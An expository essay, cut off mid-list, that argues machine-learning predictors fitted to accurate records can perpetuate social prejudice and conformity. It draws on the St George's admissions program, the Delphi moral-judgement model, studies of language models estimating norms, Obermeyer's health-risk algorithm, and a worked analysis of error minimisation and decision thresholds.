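# How Predictors Trained on Accurate Data Entrench Social Prejudice and Conformity

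## The argument and the background it needs

A predictor is a computer model that takes a description of a case, such as a job application, and uses past examples to make a guess about it. A predictor can harm a group even when its data have none of the faults people often look for, such as wrong entries or a sample that left the group out. If the people whose conduct the data record held prejudices, an accurate record of their conduct includes those prejudices, and a model that fits the record closely will repeat them. An early and well-documented case comes from the admissions office of a London medical school.

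In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School and one of its admissions assessors, began to automate the first reading of applications. That reading mattered a great deal, because the school interviewed only about a quarter of its applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose, wrote a program to make the same choices, and kept modifying it. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an article in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90-95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. (IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes the same figure as agreement in 90 to 95% of cases.) By 1982 the computer did all the initial selection. Franglen mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped that a program would be more consistent than a group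 of assessors.

The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, passed an office where an administrator was running the program, and asked him to change two entries on one application. Collier (2020) recalls in *A Racist Episode* that the candidate scored 19 as a white man, which would earn an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which would not, because higher scores were worse. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body, which opened an inquiry. According to IEEE Spectrum, the Commission found that a non-European name added 15 points to an applicant's score and being a woman added 3 on average, which together equal the 18-point gap Collier saw. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and four days later a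 minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven, according to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 applicants a year, out of 2,000, may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

The program was, in Lowry and Macpherson's words, "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". The school had tested it by whether it agreed with the panel, and by that test it worked. St George's still had a better record than most London medical schools; 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster Medical School.

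### How a predictor learns from labels

Franglen found his rules by hand. Modern predictors get their rules automatically, through a procedure called supervised learning, but the aim in both cases is to match a set of recorded answers.

Take a bank that wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan, the running example in Suresh and Guttag (2021), *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*. The bank collects past cases. For each one it has a description (income, occupation, existing debts), whose items go by the name of features, and it has a label, the recorded answer that the model must learn to reproduce, such as "repaid" or "did not repay". With 1,000 past cases, the bank might use 600 for training, 100 to choose between versions of the model, and 300 for a final test on cases that played no part in training. During training an algorithm makes guesses, compares them with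 the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the guesses come closer. In symbols, if *x*ᵢ is the description of case *i* and *y*ᵢ its label, the algorithm looks for a function *f* that makes the average error small:

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of training cases, and the loss function ℓ gives the penalty for guessing *f*(*x*ᵢ) when the recorded answer was *y*ᵢ.

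That expression does not depend on whether a label was deserved. The final test does not check this either, since its labels usually come from the same source as the training labels. Many tests for bias have the same limitation. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that most statistical definitions of model bias treat the recorded labels as correct, even when those labels are a bank's own past approvals.

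Training aims to make a model generalise, so that it does well on people who were not in its training data. The model does this by learning whatever regularities help. The *Introduction* to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning contrasts the link between smoking and cancer, which we want a model to learn, with the stereotype that girls like pink and boys like blue, which we might prefer it not to learn. A learning algorithm has no general way to tell them apart, because the difference lies in social norms and moral judgements, not in the statistics. Removing a sensitive attribute such as gender from the data seldom solves the problem. Programmers' résumés with gender removed may still include the age at which each person began to program, which in our society correlates with gender and is also relevant to the job.

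### Events, decisions and opinions

Labels differ in what they are records of, and a good deal of the later argument turns on the difference.

Some labels record an event, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or a defendant appeared in court. These labels come closest to plain fact, but they have gaps. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lent to them, so the people it refused are missing from the record. Some labels that appear to record only an event also reflect other people's decisions. Designers of criminal risk scores want to predict crime, but they cannot observe it directly, so they use rearrest instead. An arrest is a real event, but a police officer decided to make it, which is why *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats rearrest as a measure with social bias built in. Sales figures have a milder form of this problem because, as Barocas,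 Hardt and Narayanan note, customers may respond better to some salespeople than to others.

Other labels record a past decision, such as a school admitting an applicant or a bank approving a loan. An accurate label of this kind shows only that someone with the power to decide made that decision. The St George's program had labels of this kind, the gradings that assessors had given.

Other labels record an opinion, such as a manager's rating of an employee, a teacher's grade on an essay, or a paid rater's judgement that the behaviour in a description is rude. Such labels may be accurate only as a record of what the raters thought. Researchers and companies have trained models on human ratings of physical attractiveness, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report that all of these classifiers gave higher scores to lighter skin.

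Real datasets mix the three kinds. In the bank example, Suresh and Guttag suggest as a label whether a person "received and/or paid back" a loan. This label combines the bank's decision to lend with an event, the person's repayment.

### Errors in the data and injustice in the world

The word "bias" covers two different complaints about data, which *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) separates. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement. Societal bias concerns objectionable social arrangements, which the data may record accurately. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) describes societal bias as a mismatch between the world as it is and the world as it should be. Mitchell and colleagues apply the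 distinction to crime. Where policing is racist, arrest figures are a statistically biased measure of crime. Even if we could measure crime perfectly, the data would still reflect society's choices, including what to define as a crime.

The difference matters in practice when somebody tries to fix a model. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She suspects that the training data has too few female cases, adds more, and the model improves. Her co-worker has trained a model on résumés and human ratings of the candidates, and finds that it rarely predicts that a woman is suitable. He also adds more women to the data, but nothing changes, because the same kind of people rated the new résumés.

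Their framework identifies seven sources of harm, classified by the stage at which each enters. Representation bias arises when the sample under-represents part of the population. For example, about 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, come from the United States and 1% from China. Measurement bias arises when a feature or label is a poor stand-in for what the designers want to know, or a worse stand-in for some groups than for others. Aggregation bias results from using one model for groups that need different ones, and learning bias from a training objective that widens gaps in performance. Evaluation bias enters when developers test a model on data unlike the cases it will meet. Deployment bias enters when people use a model for a purpose it was not built for, such as when a court uses a tool for predicting future crime to help decide the length of a sentence.

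The remaining source, historical bias, matters most for predictors trained on accurate data. Suresh and Guttag define it as bias that arises "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled", when the present or past state of the world "leads to a model that produces harmful outcomes". Their example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a computer derives from large bodies of text to represent the meanings of words. Embeddings derived from a particular decade's texts reflect that decade's biases about women and ethnic minorities, and words like "nurse" and "engineer" each lie close to words for one sex.

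They also show formally where historical bias arises. Let *X* and *Y* be the true features and outcomes across a whole population. A sampling function *s* selects some of the people, and two measuring functions, *r* and *t*, turn their *X* and *Y* into the recorded versions *X′* and *Y′*. Representation bias comes from *s* or from a badly chosen population, and measurement bias comes from *r* and *t*. Historical bias is in the distribution of *X* and *Y* themselves, so it remains even if all three functions are perfect.

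Human ratings are hard to classify in this scheme. Suresh and Guttag usually count them as a source of measurement bias, because an employer uses the rating as a stand-in for true qualification. But someone who treats the same ratings as a record of the raters' views will find no error in them. Inspecting the data does not always settle the matter. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) finds that measurement bias and historical bias leave very similar patterns in the observable data but call for different remedies, and that which one is present may depend on one's moral assumptions.

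### The five premises

Mayson (2019), writing about criminal justice in the *Yale Law Journal*, attributes the problem to prediction itself. All prediction uses the past to guess at the future, so in a racially stratified society any method of prediction, including a judge's hunch, projects past inequalities forward. The argument about accurate data goes further. Its conclusion is that a predictor can make a prejudice or a prevailing norm last longer than it otherwise would have. A norm here is a shared expectation about how people, or people of a certain kind, behave or should behave. The argument has five premises.

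1. Accuracy: the data record correctly, and from a fair sample, how people in a society behave, decide and judge, including their prejudices and prevailing norms.
2. Reproduction: a predictor trained to match those data copies the prejudices and norms in them, and so favours people who fit the usual pattern.
3. Authority: people trust a view more, or challenge it less, when it reaches them as the output of a predictor than when another person voices it.
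4. Feedback: people act on the outputs, their changed beliefs and behaviour become later data, and the prejudice or norm lasts longer than it would have without the predictor.
5. Wrong: this is a harm that counts morally against the predictor, even if none of its predictions was false.

If all five hold, a predictor trained on accurate data can entrench prejudice and conformity, and can be open to moral objection for doing so, even though nobody made a mistake in collecting the data or fitting the model.

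Different writers have argued for each step. On reproduction, Mitchell and colleagues hold that a model will carry over unfair patterns to the extent that those patterns are predictive. On conformity, Birhane (2022) argues in *Automating Ambiguity* that classification systems favor people who fit the status quo and treat people on the margins as outliers or edge cases. The best-known image for the authority premise comes from a 2016 talk in which the programmer and essayist Maciej Ceglowski called machine learning "money laundering for bias", a mathematical apparatus that makes the existing state of things look logically inevitable. The program at St George's had some of this authority. A senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and, Collier writes, saw nothing wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum, many of the staff regarded it as unquestionable.

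*Pretrained AI Models* (2019) describes a feedback loop that works as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The pattern is familiar from the economics of statistical discrimination, which means treating a person according to the average of their group. For example, a model predicts that a worker from a disadvantaged group will not benefit from training, so the employer does not pay for it. The worker does not acquire the skill, and the next round of data records a group with fewer skills.

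A model can entrench prejudice without being more prejudiced than its data. When a model does exceed the prejudice in its data, the effect is called amplification, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* predicts it in most models that use a biased measure such as rearrest as their target. Even without amplification, if the assessors at St George's had changed their minds in 1983, a program fitted to their choices from the 1970s would have kept scoring applicants the old way until somebody rewrote it. The same example suggests that feedback does not strictly depend on authority. A program that does all of the initial selection affects who becomes a doctor whether or not anyone trusts its scores, although staff who distrust it are more likely to examine how it works.

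The premises about accuracy, reproduction, authority and feedback are empirical, but they need different kinds of evidence. We can check accuracy by looking at how people collected the data. Reproduction is partly a mathematical question, authority requires experiments on people, and feedback requires observation over time. The fifth premise is moral, and no measurement can establish it. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) makes the related point that when we correct a model, we can observe the loss of accuracy, but the gain depends on a belief that we should not try to replicate the world we observe. The word "prejudice" already brings some of that belief into the empirical premises, because anyone who calls a recorded pattern a prejudice has judged it. A predictor trained on people's opinions about rudeness would also help preserve the norm against pushing into a queue,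 and few people would consider that wrong.

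## What accurate data about social norms are accurate about

The argument starts from the premise that data can record a society's prejudices and norms correctly. Whether they do depends on the claim that someone wants the data to support. "Most people in this town think that two men should not hold hands in public" is a claim about a population, and a well-run survey could show that it is true. "Two men should not hold hands in public" is a claim about how people ought to behave. No survey of the town could establish it, and it may be false however many people there believe it. Claims about what people do or believe are descriptive, and claims about what is right, or what someone ought to do, are normative. (Social scientists also call a behaviour normative when most people do it, which causes some confusion in this debate.)

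A dataset of moral opinions, however good, is evidence only of what people think. But a model that learns to reproduce those opinions usually outputs them in people's own words, such as "it's wrong" or "it's rude", without adding "most people in this town think". A reader can easily mistake this description of local opinion for a moral judgment.

### Delphi and its critics

The best-documented example is Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Visitors typed in an action and got back a short judgement, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team took a language model with 11 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million examples of moral judgements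 by paid online workers.

The judgements came from existing datasets. The largest, Social Chemistry, began with about 104,000 everyday situations taken from an advice column, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums, including one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Workers then wrote rules of thumb about the situations, for example that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. The 1.7 million training examples do not represent 1.7 million separate opinions, because the Delphi team made many of them by rewording a rule, reversing it, or adding details about the setting.

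Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a descriptive model, meant to capture "people think abandoning babies is bad" rather than "abandoning babies is bad". They had it learn from examples instead of programming in moral principles because AI systems of the time could not reliably apply an abstract principle to a messy case, and because people have not agreed on the principles, so scientists who chose some would be imposing their own values. They trace the approach to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a theorist could look for common patterns in many people's moral judgements. Unlike the Norm Bank, his procedure admitted only the considered judgements of competent judges, meaning people who are informed, reasonable and not deciding in their own interest. By 1971 he held that ethical theory must also let principles of justice overrule some widely held beliefs. Jiang and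 colleagues agree, and say that Delphi carries out mainly the bottom-up half of this method.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, reject the claim that Delphi is descriptive. They argue that a moral judgement is a statement of how things ought to be, so a system that outputs moral judgements is normative whatever its makers intended. At best, such a model can mimic the people who supplied its data. If it presents their most common answer as "it's wrong", it substitutes the majority view for the correct one.

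They compare this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close. The method worked because the ox had a weight that somebody could check. They hold that moral questions have no answer of that kind. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which is present in much of Europe and shared by most of the population in some areas. A model trained on moral judgements from such an area could inherit the prejudice. Its output would then be false if read as a verdict on Roma, even though most people in the area do disapprove of them.

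Jiang and colleagues do not take a side on whether moral questions have true answers, but they note that someone who thinks so could treat moral judgements like guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, with the average approaching the truth. A little algebra shows when this would work. Suppose that the right rating of some action is *m*, and that rater *i* gives the rating

*r*ᵢ = *m* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

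where *b* is a prejudice that all the raters share and *e*ᵢ is rater *i*'s individual error. The average of *n* ratings is *m* + *b* + (1/*n*) Σ *e*ᵢ. If the individual errors are independent and as often too high as too low, the last term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The shared prejudice *b* stays exactly as large as it was. People guessing the weight of an ox have little reason to err in the same direction, but people who grew up with the same prejudice do. So even someone who believes in moral truth should not expect more raters to remove a prejudice that the raters have in common, and Jiang and colleagues themselves list shared prejudice as a crucial limitation of their approach.

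Delphi's developers reply to Talat and colleagues mainly by comparing Delphi to an opinion survey. The World Values Survey has asked people about their moral views since 1981 and reports the most common answers by country, and nobody supposes that the social scientists who run it endorse those answers. The developers say Delphi's outputs can be interpreted the same way. They also told users not to rely on Delphi for advice.

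A model could report moral opinions as a survey does, but Delphi did not. A survey report gives the question, the population and the share who agreed, while Delphi's output was just "it's wrong". It could give that same answer whether 55% or 99% of raters would condemn an action. An output such as "about 55% of our American raters would call this wrong" would be comparable to a survey result. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) claims that models of this sort are "unsafe at any accuracy". The survey-style wording would also answer that claim, at least as far as it rests on the model's output being a prescription, because the output would only report what the raters think.

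The language used to describe Delphi was unhelpful. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the institute first billed it as a "moral machine". Within days, after visitors had drawn racist and sexist answers from Delphi, the institute added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards it required users to accept a set of terms. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* said that scientists had taught the software "to make moral pronouncements". These descriptions do not show that Delphi changed anyone's mind.

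*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) notes that Delphi's developers released updates to stop it from producing racist and sexist judgements. If Delphi were meant only to describe its raters' views, such a judgement would be a fault only if it misreported them. Some of Delphi's outputs surely did misreport them. It rated genocide as "okay" if it creates jobs, which hardly any rater can have believed. But a racist judgement that matched the raters' views would have been accurate, and the developers would still have wanted to remove it.

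Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on about 8,000 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property", which they made by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities. They counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the sentences overall, and with 6.1% of those about socio-economic groups such as poor and homeless people. When the team changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Disagreement with the original wording might reflect a view that homeless people do not deserve a right, or the fact that many of them cannot exercise it in practice. In the second case, the data could be right about how homeless people live, but the output would still count as an error in a test of what they are owed.

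### Whose opinions the data record

Even as a description, "people think this is wrong" does not specify which people. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi adapted versions of standard questionnaires that psychologists use to measure moral outlook. Its answers put the most weight on personal autonomy, care and fairness, and the least on group loyalty. This is roughly the outlook of younger and more liberal Americans. It also fits what is known about the paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the platform that supplied the judgements. They tend to be younger and better educated than the American population, and are more likely to be white and to be Democrats.

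The Delphi team later narrowed its claim to one its data can support. The earlier paper presents Delphi as predicting "people's ethical judgments" and reports that it gave "the correct judgment" for 92.8% of test examples. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that predicts the judgements "of US participants", mostly educated white workers, and report that its outputs matched those workers' labels 92.8% of the time. They add that Delphi is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide to everyday moral decisions.

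More recent studies explicitly ask language models to estimate what a named population would say. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages, and they were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were. Among models released later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 closer than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 96%. Some estimates were far off, though. GPT-4.5 put reading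 in church at 2.73, while the Americans' average was 6.43.

The comparison with humans is less straightforward than the title suggests, because the models estimated an average while each participant gave a personal rating. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the comparison holds because a rating of appropriateness is mostly a report of what the rater believes the shared standard to be. That seems fair for someone who has never thought much about whistling in an elevator, but less fair for someone who knows that most people disapprove of praying aloud on a bus and thinks they are wrong. The measure counts that person's dissent as inaccuracy. A model that always gives the consensus view therefore scores better than every dissenter. Someone who reads only that it is "more accurate than humans" about what is appropriate may conclude that the dissenters were mistaken about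 the norm's merits, which the study did not examine.

Language models' success at estimating one country's norms does not carry over to the rest. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. The models had to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario. The differences they estimated between societies were less than half as large as those in the survey. For a typical scenario, the models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting. The correlation between estimates and survey results across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps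 because people write about such differences more openly. None of the models recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where respondents had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

Eriksson and colleagues also left out the name of the society and simply asked how appropriate each behaviour was. In three of the four models, the answers were closer to the model's own estimates for the United States than to its estimates for any other society, and in the remaining model the United States came second. The answers were not especially close to what Americans had actually said in the survey, where the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. A user who asks whether something is rude, without saying where, therefore tends to get something like the model's picture of American manners, with no sign that it belongs to anyone in particular. (The survey has a limit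 of its own, since most respondents were university students.)

### From a true observation to a claim about nature

People misread data about behaviour in the same way. Such data show that people act in a certain pattern, but rarely show why. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026), a paper about groups of AI agents, distinguishes norms from mere regularities. If every animal in a dry landscape drinks at the same pool, that is a regularity but not a norm, because the landscape explains it. A regularity is a norm only if the group maintains it by rewarding those who conform or penalising those who do not. Watching the animals drink would not show whether the group does this. Anagnou and Salge propose removing the rewards and penalties to see whether the regularity disappears.

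Survey data on sharecropping in more than 300 Indian villages show that almost everyone within a village divided the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms. The terms differed, however, even between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholding sizes. A predictor trained on contracts from one village would predict the next contract there almost perfectly, and a landowner could easily mistake its output for the natural price of labour. The landowner would need data from other villages to see that the terms could have been different.

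The philosopher Sally Haslanger analysed this kind of mistake in *On Being Objective and Being Objectified* (1993). Her essay examines the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon's claim that a certain ideal of objectivity helps men treat women as objects. Haslanger describes this ideal, which she calls assumed objectivity, as a set of rules for forming beliefs and acting on them. Women's deference to men shows how these rules work.

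1. People with power make others behave in a certain way. Suppose that husbands and employers penalise women who assert themselves, so that many women learn to defer.
2. An observer notices that women defer more often than men do. This is correct.
3. The observer assumes, without checking, that the circumstances are normal, that his own social position does not affect what he observes, and that he has had no influence on the behaviour.
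4. Since he takes the regularity to be genuine in this sense, he concludes that it comes from women's nature.
5. He then makes decisions that fit this supposed nature, for instance by keeping women out of jobs that require authority. The arrangement that taught women to defer now appears to have their deference as its justification.

The observation is sound, but the observer skips a check and so generalizes from how women behave under one arrangement to how they would behave under any. Haslanger contrasts assumed objectivity with a stricter rule that a regularity is genuine only if the circumstances really are normal and the observer really has had no influence. Women's deference would fail that test. She therefore objects to the unchecked assumption, and does not conclude that we should stop observing carefully or trying to be accurate.

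A predictor fits into this sequence at the second step. Training finds regularities in past cases, and developers normally assume that future cases will resemble them. The predictions can be reliable for as long as the social arrangement lasts, but they don't show what would happen if it ended. If a model rarely predicts that a woman will become head of department, that is not a claim about women's abilities, though a manager who reads the prediction may conclude that women are less able. He may also act on the prediction without drawing that conclusion, knowing that the pattern has social causes. Haslanger's analysis therefore describes only one way an accurate record can lead to an unjust decision.

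### A correct prediction of the wrong thing

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how a prediction can be accurate about its label but misleading about what people use it to judge. The paper examined a commercial tool that helped American hospitals choose patients with complex health needs for programmes of extra care. The tool gave each patient a risk score by predicting how much their care would cost in the following year. It did not use race as an input.

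Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, so the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But at the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues found that a Black patient cost about $1,800 less a year than a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. They point to several likely reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, less trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. They calculated that the proportion of Black patients among those selected automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5% if the programme had chosen equally ill patients regardless of race.

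The spending records were accurate, and an insurer could have used the predictions to set next year's budget without making a mistake. The mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need, which led to much of what Haslanger describes. Society had produced a regularity, in which less money was spent on Black patients. Hospitals in effect took this to mean that Black patients needed less care, and then gave them less.

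Obermeyer and colleagues also tested a remedy, training a new version of the model to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost. Black patients made up 26.7% of the group with the highest scores, compared with 14.1% for a version that predicted cost. The change was possible because the hospital could measure illness separately from cost.

### Whether such data are simply inaccurate

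One objection to the whole argument, based on the health study, is that predictors trained on "accurate" data do harm only when their labels fail to measure what we care about. Cost was a poor measure of need, just as arrests are a poor measure of crime and a manager's ratings are a poor measure of ability. If every case is like these, the problem is measurement bias, which statisticians already understand, and prejudice in accurate data is not a separate subject.

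The objection is right that a dataset is accurate only relative to some claim. How far the objection succeeds depends on whether there is a further fact behind the label that someone could in principle record instead. The answer differs for labels that record events, decisions and opinions.

For data about events, the objection succeeds when the event stands in for something else, as cost did for need and rearrest does for crime, but fails when the event is what the user wants to know. Suppose that one group repays loans less often because its members earn less for the same work and have no family savings to get them through a bad month. Leaving aside the applicants it refused, the bank has accurate records of repayment, which is what it wants to predict. No better label would remove the difference between the groups. This is a plain case of historical bias, because the injustice lies in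 the wages and savings, and an accurate record of repayment includes their effects.

The objection usually succeeds for past decisions. The assessors' gradings at St George's were supposed to pick out people who would make good doctors, and the school could have checked them against how its students later performed. But some decisions can't be checked against a separate fact. If a firm hires for "cultural fit", and fitting in means being someone the present staff approve of, then their approval determines who fits in. A model trained on those approvals can be entirely accurate about who fits in, and it will reproduce whatever prejudices influenced them.

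Similarly, only some opinions can be checked against independent facts. A supervisor's rating of how many orders a worker packs can be corrected by counting the orders. A rating of how professional a hairstyle looks can't be corrected this way, because looking professional depends largely on what people think looks professional. If raters mark down hairstyles that are common among Black women, no better instrument would reveal how professional those hairstyles "really" look. People ought not to judge hair this way, but that is a moral criticism of the standard, not a correction to the measurement.

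Someone who believes in moral truth might object that prejudiced raters do make a measurement error, because there is a fact about how people should treat Roma and these raters get it wrong. On this view, *b* is an error even if every rater shares it. Even if this is true, an audit of the data could not find the error, since the sample can be fair, every answer can be recorded accurately, and a second group of raters from the same society would agree with the first. Estimating *b* requires a moral judgement from outside the data. So even if the data are inaccurate in this sense, ordinary statistical methods cannot deal with the problem.

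Opinion data can sometimes guide behaviour. In etiquette, what people think largely determines what is right. Eating with the left hand is offensive in parts of India largely because people there find it offensive, so Delphi's answer that it is "normal" there was wrong both as a description and as advice. But the Norm Bank mixed such conventions with other kinds of judgement. Jiang and colleagues did this deliberately, citing psychologists who find no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. Talat and colleagues object that Delphi also answered "it's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is a matter of health. A reader who takes the majority's opinion as guidance will seldom go far wrong on table manners but can do serious harm when the opinion is about Roma, and the reader can't tell from the form of the output which kind of judgement it is.

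## How minimising error favours people who fit the norm

Training reduces a predictor's average error, so we can test the reproduction premise by working out what the predictor with the smallest possible error would output. That depends on how the loss function penalises wrong guesses. Under one standard loss function, this predictor outputs the average of the judgements people made about similar cases, and under another it outputs the most common judgement.

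### The best possible predictor

Suppose many people share the same description *x*, so the model receives identical information about all of them, but their recorded labels *Y* differ. The model has to make the same guess, *c*, for everyone with that description. Finding the best guess for each description separately also gives the best predictor overall, because the total error is the sum of the errors for each description.

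Squared error sets the penalty at the square of the distance between the guess and the label. For people with description *x*, the average penalty is

E[(*Y* − *c*)² | *x*] = Var(*Y* | *x*) + (E[*Y* | *x*] − *c*)²

where E[*Y* | *x*] is the group's average label and Var(*Y* | *x*), the variance, measures how widely the labels spread around that average. The choice of *c* has no effect on the variance. The other term falls to zero when *c* equals the average, so the best guess is the average label for people with that description.

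Zero-one error gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The average penalty for guessing *c* for everyone in a group is the share of the group whose label differs from *c*, which is smallest when *c* is the most common label. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, illustrates this by predicting the sex of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from the number of rings on the shell. For each number of rings, we predict whichever sex is more common. In the book's data, this means predicting "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. The rule gets every female with seven rings wrong, but no other rule based on rings alone makes fewer mistakes.

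How much a minority opinion affects a prediction depends on which kind of error the predictor minimises. In an example adapted from *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017), 80% of raters score an action +1 (acceptable) and 20% score it −1 (unacceptable). The best guess is 0.6 under squared error and 1 under zero-one error. The minority lowers the first guess a little, to a score that no rater gave, and has no effect on the second.

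Extra training data does not remove a prejudice from a model, just as extra raters do not remove a prejudice they all share. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* divides a trained model's error into three parts: the error that even the best predictor makes, the error added if the model is too simple to represent the pattern, and the error added because the training sample is limited. More data shrinks only the third part, which brings the model closer to the best predictor of its type. If that predictor repeats a prejudice, more data makes the model repeat it more exactly.

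Suppose a firm's managers have promoted 60% of assertive candidates and 40% of quiet ones, although both did equally good work. With records of only ten candidates of each kind, the quiet candidates would have the higher promotion rate by chance about one time in eight, and a model fitted to those records would score them higher. With a thousand of each, chance would practically never put the quiet candidates ahead, and the model would reproduce the managers' preference almost exactly. Developers often add a term to the training objective that pulls the model's internal numbers towards zero. This would weaken the preference when there are few records, but the term has less effect as records accumulate.

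### From 60 and 40 to 100 and 0

Now suppose the firm has 200 new candidates, half assertive and half quiet, and style is the model's only input. The best predictor under squared error gives each assertive candidate a score of 60% and each quiet candidate 40%. These scores reproduce the managers' preference without adding to it. They are calibrated, meaning that managers would promote 60% of the candidates who score 60%.

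But the firm needs a yes or a no for each candidate. If it promotes everyone who scores above 50%, it promotes all 100 assertive candidates and none of the quiet ones, so a gap of 20 percentage points becomes a gap of 100. The threshold caused this amplification, since the scores matched the records.

The threshold rule also matches the managers' decisions more often than a rule that keeps to their proportions. It disagrees with what they would have decided in 80 of the 200 cases, while choosing 60 assertive and 40 quiet candidates at random would disagree in 96 on average. A firm that looks for the rule with the fewest errors will therefore choose the one that exaggerates its managers' preference. A ranking can have the same effect without an explicit threshold. If the firm fills 100 posts from the top of the list, assertive candidates get all of them.

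However, only a threshold between 40% and 60% separates the two kinds of candidate. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* derives a general rule in which the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the firm considers a wrong promotion twice as bad as a missed one, it should promote only candidates who score at least two thirds, and none do. If it considers a missed promotion twice as bad, the threshold falls to one third and it should promote everyone.

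A threshold can even remove the gap once the model has more information about each person. Suppose half the assertive candidates and half the quiet ones have a strong track record, and the rest have an ordinary one. Managers promoted 80% of assertive candidates with a strong record and 40% of those with an ordinary one, compared with 60% and 20% of quiet candidates. The overall promotion rates are still 60% and 40%, but the outcome now depends heavily on where the firm sets the threshold.

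| Threshold | Assertive candidates promoted | Quiet candidates promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 50% | 0% |

At a threshold of 50%, decisions depend only on track record. So turning scores into decisions often causes amplification, but not always. Reproduction in the scores is much harder to avoid. Among candidates with the same track record, quiet ones still score 20 points lower, and the best predictor will include that difference whenever its input reveals a candidate's style, directly or through something correlated with it.

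### Conformity within one gender

The promotion example compares two kinds of candidate, as most tests for bias compare women with men. A model could pass such a test and still favour women who fit a masculine norm over those who do not. *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2021) looks for this in classifiers that guess a person's occupation from a short biography, a task used in online recruiting to find candidates.

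"Bias in Bios" used 397,340 biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, each written with either "she" or "he". The researchers removed names, titles and pronouns and trained classifiers on the remaining text. The label was the person's occupation, so it did not record anyone's opinion of how women ought to be.

To measure conformity, the researchers trained a second model, the norm scorer, to predict whether a biography had used "she" or "he". A high score means the text resembles the women's biographies in the data. They gave women and men equal weight within each occupation, so that the scorer could not succeed just by recognising occupations such as nurse or surgeon. It was correct 68% of the time. In an earlier study, American students had rated how feminine or masculine 600 words were, and the importance the scorer gave to individual words had a correlation of 0.68 with those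 ratings.

The test itself used only the women's biographies and had three steps.

1. Within each occupation, the researchers ranked the women by the probability that the classifier gave to their true occupation.
2. They ranked the same women by norm score and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.
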